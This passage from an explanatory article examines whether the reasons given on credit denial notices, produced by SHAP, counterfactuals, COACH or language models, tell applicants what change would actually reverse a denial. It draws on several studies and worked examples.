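Choosing between accurate models could also help a lender avoid giving awkward reasons. In Thackshanaramana's analysis of income data, the logistic regression's top features included sex, while XGBoost's included marital status and relationship. Both models made the same predictions for the people compared. US law bars lenders from basing credit decisions on sex or marital status, but the example shows that a reassuring explanation of one model isn't evidence about another, so an explanation of a model the lender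 rejected can't replace an explanation of the one it used.

A lender can make these cases easy to tell apart by storing the model version, the applicant's inputs, the references and any random seed with each notice. An examiner could then rerun the explanation and check whether it produces the same reasons.

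## Whether changing a stated factor would change the decision

A reason can be accurate and still be poor advice. An applicant who reads "utilization" on a notice may pay down a card and apply again. But that reason is based on utilization's share of a past difference between two scores, while the effect of paying down the card depends on how the lender's model will score the changed record.

Even with a scorecard, changing one stated factor may not change the decision. The applicant in the earlier example had 65 points and needed 110. Matching the passing average on payment history would add 30 points, and matching it on utilization would add 25. Neither change is enough alone, but both together would bring the total to 120.

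With a scorecard, each improvement at least adds a fixed number of points. In a model with interactions, it may achieve nothing. Suppose an applicant has an unpaid collection and a card at its limit. The reference has neither problem and log-odds of −3, and the lender declines everyone above −1.39. A penalty of 4 could depend on the two problems in either of these ways:

| When the penalty applies | Baseline Shapley shares | Log-odds now | Log-odds after paying the collection |
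|---|---|---|---|
| Either problem is enough | 2 and 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Both problems are needed | 2 and 2 | 1 | −3 |

The notice would give the same two reasons whether the penalty requires both problems or just one. If it requires both, paying the collection leads to approval. If either is enough, the applicant who pays the collection gets the same score and is declined again.

### The impossibility theorem

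Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general limit on what anyone can learn about a model's response to changes from attributions alone. The theorem covers attribution methods with two properties:

- **Completeness.** This is the efficiency axiom under another name: the shares add up to the whole gap.
- **Linearity.** If the model is a sum of single-feature curves, each feature gets the share it would get if its own curve were the whole model.

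SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. The theorem concerns one feature and a range of values around the applicant's, such as 10 percentage points of utilization in either direction. It assumes that the feature varies continuously and that some references have values outside this range. It also assumes that, for any behavior someone wants to detect inside the range, the model class includes models that behave that way there and are piecewise linear (made of connected straight lines) outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this when the behavior is also piecewise linear.

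Suppose someone sees all the attributions and has to decide whether risk rises or falls with utilization inside the range. Let *a* be the lowest probability of answering correctly for any model in which it rises, and *b* the lowest for any model in which it falls. Then, for every possible way of reading the attributions,

a + b ≤ 1

A person who ignores the attributions and flips a coin, fair or not, gets exactly 1. "No better than random guessing" therefore refers to the success rates a reader can guarantee across the whole class of models.

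Two models of utilization show how the proof works. The applicant is at 80 percent and the only reference is at 20 percent. In model A, the log-odds of default rise by 0.25 for every 10 points of utilization. In model B, they rise by 0.35 for every 10 points up to 70 percent, then fall by 0.25 per 10 points. Utilization gets a share of 1.5 in both models, but cutting it from 80 to 70 percent lowers the log-odds by 0.25 in model A and raises them by 0.25 in model B. Someone who sees only the share can't distinguish the two models, so any method that makes them more likely to be right about one makes them less likely to be right about the other. The general proof does the same for any behavior and any share by adjusting the model outside the range in question until it gives the required share.

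Neither model has an interaction, and a share of 1.5 faithfully accounts for the gap in both. The theorem therefore doesn't show that attributions misstate why an applicant scored worse than a reference. It concerns guarantees across a whole class of models, so it also doesn't show that readers usually draw the wrong conclusion with the models lenders use. A monotonic constraint on utilization would exclude model B, and the direction of utilization's effect would be known before anyone calculated a share.

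Bilodeau and colleagues also tested neural networks on eight datasets, including one of credit approvals. They asked whether a small increase in a feature would raise the output more than a small decrease, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. Local slopes and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, which makes sense because they measure the effects of small changes. The results show how poorly the attributions work as advice about small changes, but the experiments didn't test whether the attributions explain the gap between an applicant and people who passed.

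The theorem does not limit a lender that can run its own model. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then scoring many altered records. For example, a lender can change utilization to 70 percent in the applicant's record and score it again to see the result.

### Later work on what explanations reveal

The theorem's assumption about straight lines leaves out tree models, whose scores move in steps. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) gives related results that include trees. In that paper, an explanation is informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other records that the applicant's own score leaves possible. SHAP values are uninformative if the model could be a decision tree of any depth, but informative if the recipient knows that the tree is shallow. Seeing explanations for many applicants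 doesn't help with trees of unlimited depth, because a small change to the tree can satisfy each explanation without restricting its other predictions.

A limit on splits per path doesn't automatically put a boosted model in the favorable category, because hundreds of shallow trees added together can divide applicants into as many groups as one very deep tree. Günther and colleagues consider explanations helpful for exploring data and finding bugs, but argue that people affected by a decision also need to know how simple or stable the model is. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different limitation, that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

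### Feature responsiveness scores

Cheon, Wernerfelt and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, measure directly whether changing one feature could reverse a denial:

responsiveness = permitted changes to the feature that lead to approval / all permitted changes to the feature

The permitted changes exclude impossible ones, such as becoming younger, and include side effects, such as growing older while building a longer account history. In one example, an applicant has three loans and no guarantor. The model would approve the applicant with two loans or none, but not with one. Two of the three possible changes therefore lead to approval, so the number of loans has a score of 2/3. Adding a guarantor always leads to approval, so that feature has a score of 1, and age has a score of 0.

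The researchers applied this to three credit datasets and compared the results with the four features that SHAP ranked highest. The table shows percentages of the applicants denied by XGBoost models:

| Dataset | No permitted change works | Two or more features must change | One feature is enough | SHAP names at least one such feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO home equity | 53.1% | 21.6% | 25.3% | 17.7% |
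| German credit | 11.8% | 20.0% | 68.2% | 0.9% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 11.5% | 12.5% | 76.0% | 56.7% |

Cheon and colleagues emphasize that for 82.3 percent of denied applicants in the home equity data, none of the four SHAP features could reverse the denial alone. Most of these cases would occur with any list of features, because for 74.7 percent of denied applicants no single feature could have reversed the denial. Among the rest, the SHAP list included a feature that could for about 70 percent. On the German data, it did so for only 0.9 percent of the applicants who had such a feature. Only 9 of the 36 features there could change, and SHAP usually selected others. Restricting it to changeable features raised the share to 32.7 percent.

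Changing a stated factor may not reverse a denial, because a large share of the gap often comes from something the applicant can't change, or can't change enough. Interactions between features are not the main cause. Logistic regression has no interactions in log-odds, yet for 77.3 percent of denials on the home equity data and all denials on the German data, none of SHAP's four features was useful.

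Naming a responsive feature can still mislead an applicant who isn't told which way or how much to change it. In a version of the Give Me Some Credit data with continuous features, one applicant had 99 percent utilization. The model would have approved the application at 66 or 50 percent, but not at 55 percent. Another applicant earned $4,100 a month and could gain approval through a change in income only if it fell by at least $581. Monotonic constraints would rule out both results.

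### Counterfactual explanations and their assumptions

A counterfactual explanation describes a changed record that would have led to a different decision, for example "had you earned $5,000 more, we would have approved your application". *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) defines the ideal explanation as the one that changes the record least. It also notes that many such records exist and that a varied set is often more informative than the closest one.

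*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) argues that this kind of advice leaves out much of what an applicant needs to know. One action often changes several features at once. Suppose a lender gives 2 points for every $10,000 of income and 1 point for every year in the current job, and requires 14. An applicant who earns $50,000 and has been in the job for three years gets 13 points. The counterfactual is an income of $55,000, which would bring the total to 14. But if the applicant gets that salary by changing jobs, the years in the job fall to zero and the total drops to 11. If the applicant instead stays six more months and gets a raise of only $2,500, the time and the raise each add half a point, and the total reaches 14.

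The lender also has to judge how hard each change would be for the applicant. Someone who needs a loan now may prefer to look for better pay, while someone who can wait may find it much easier to stay six more months in the same job. A distance calculated from the spread of values in the training data doesn't measure that difficulty. The lender would have to ask about the applicant's circumstances, which would intrude somewhat on their privacy. Barocas and colleagues also warn that choosing which changes to disclose gives lenders power they could use for their own benefit. Offering more alternatives would reduce that power but would gradually reveal the model.

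Time causes another difficulty. An applicant may spend a year following the advice, only to find that the lender has replaced the model.

### Explanation cards

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes stating some of these assumptions next to the explanation. Its example is a 32-year-old who earns $50,000, has $4,000 in an account, and learns that a balance of $14,000 would lead to approval. She might plan to save the extra $10,000 over two years. Her plan assumes that a balance above $14,000 would also lead to approval, and that the advice will still be valid when she is 34.

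An explanation card shows the applicant which of these assumptions hold. The advice on the sample loan card, which comes from a decision tree trained on German credit data, is to open a savings account and save 100 marks. According to the card, any higher amount also works, but the advice fails if the applicant opens a checking account. Housing doesn't matter, but changes in other features, such as job or number of dependents, may alter the decision.

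The researchers prove that a counterfactual is informative, in their earlier sense, if it comes with a surrounding region in which the decision stays the same. The region could still be too small to be useful, so the card has to include its size. Describing the region is easy for one small tree but could be difficult for hundreds of trees with many features. The card describes only the current model.

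Their card for SHAP illustrates interactions with a heart disease example. SHAP values for age rise with age among similar patients, but raising one patient's age lowers that patient's predicted risk. This can happen because changing age also changes the SHAP values of the other features. The card therefore includes the highest and lowest changes in the prediction when the researchers vary age for each patient in the group. If these are far apart, the SHAP plot is a poor guide to the effect of changing age. A lender could check credit utilization in the same way before telling applicants that lowering it would help.

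### Comparing two applicants through a model's trees

COACH, a method for boosted trees, looks for an approved applicant whom a declined applicant could imitate. *Leaf Values as Coordinates* (Luzio, 2026) uses the fact that a boosted model's log-odds are the sum of one number from each tree. If two applicants reach the same final group, or leaf, in a tree, that tree adds nothing to the difference in their log-odds. For every other tree, COACH assigns the difference between the applicants' numbers to the feature at the split where their paths separate, then adds up these differences for each feature.

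One applicant in the FICO home equity data had a predicted probability of a good outcome of 0.151, and the lender's threshold was 0.50. COACH compared this person with an approved applicant at 0.733:

| Feature | Declined applicant | Approved applicant | Assigned difference in log-odds | Effect of changing it alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revolving utilization | 81% | 0% | 2.260 | 1.110 |
| Average account age | 38 months | 74 months | 0.182 | 0.291 |
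| Age of oldest account | 85 months | 160 months | 0.197 | 0.081 |
| Installment loans with a balance | 1 | 2 | 0.050 | 0.029 |
| Installment burden | Missing | 84% | 0.045 | 0.013 |
| Total | | | 2.734 | 1.524 |

COACH assigns 83 percent of the gap to revolving utilization. But cutting utilization alone to zero would raise the probability only to about 0.35, so the lender would still decline the application.

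Luzio calls the explanation exact because the assigned differences always add up to the gap, which a reviewer can check without the model. But there is more than one way to divide the gap among the features. If a single tree represents the earlier model of short history and high utilization, COACH assigns the entire gap of 4 to whichever feature the tree splits on first. Two trees can therefore produce opposite explanations even if each person gets the same score from both.

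The study is more useful for showing how much success rates fall when recommendations are limited to changes people can make. The applicant in the table, for example, can't make existing accounts three years older. When Luzio allowed only possible changes, the share of COACH's recommendations that led to approval fell from 97 to 65 percent on the home equity data and from 100 to 32 percent on Taiwanese credit card data. The share for NICE, a method that changes far fewer features, fell from 98 to 37 percent and from 100 to 12 percent. COACH had an advantage because it considered feasibility when choosing whom to imitate. When both methods removed impossible changes only afterward, their average success rates over three datasets were 45 and 41 percent. Luzio considers even COACH's better average of 57 percent too low for use.

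### Advice from language models

The "either is enough" pattern also causes trouble when language models explain denials. Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, describes a family applying for public housing who have more than $100,000 in assets and own a suitable home, either of which bars them. A language model's explanation correctly cites the assets, but if the family reduces them and reapplies, the agency denies them again because of the home.

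Arunkumar tested 20 language models on seven sets of rules covering computer access, food assistance, public housing and student aid. An explanation passed if changing the facts it cited, without changing the request itself, could reverse the denial. When several independent reasons applied, the strongest models passed 92 to 99 percent of the time and the smallest 23 to 70 percent. With four or more reasons, the strongest averaged 84 percent.

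Checking whether the stated reasons were correct identified failed explanations no better than chance. A language model asked to judge whether acting on an explanation would work ranked a working explanation above a failing one 97 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent when asked whether the reasons were correct. Telling the models to list every rule behind the denial helped the weaker ones considerably.

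An explanation can pass this test by citing the correct facts and still recommend the wrong change. Arunkumar asked three of the smaller models to state exactly what the person should change, then applied those changes. The changes reversed the denial only 17 to 21 percent of the time.

These were yes-or-no rules, which resemble a lender's automatic denials more than its credit scores. With a score, an applicant who can't fix one problem may be able to make up for it elsewhere. But a lender that uses a language model to write advice can still run the same check by changing the applicant's record as the advice recommends and scoring it again.

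### What a notice has to include

US law does not require an adverse action notice to offer advice. A lender doesn't have to say whether a factor was too high or too low, or how much it would have to change for the application to be approved. Barocas and colleagues point out that neither of the two example methods in the official commentary compares the applicant with the decision boundary, so the reasons they produce may be serious weaknesses that no one could fix quickly.

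The educational purpose of the notices doesn't change this. Shanklin and colleagues take it as a reason to direct applicants to consequential problems and errors, but they don't conclude that the notices must tell people how to qualify.

Advice on how to reverse a denial can't replace the reasons for it. Cheon and colleagues suggest withholding explanations from people who could not reverse their denial through any permitted change, and alerting developers or regulators instead. A US lender could not do this, because those people have the same right to reasons as other denied applicants.

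A lender can give advice separately from the reason codes, after testing it on the applicant's record. For example, it could write, "Your application would have met our standard on the date of this decision if your utilization had been below 30 percent and nothing else in your file had been different." Before sending this, the lender should score the record at several utilization values below 30 percent, adjusting the balance to match each time.
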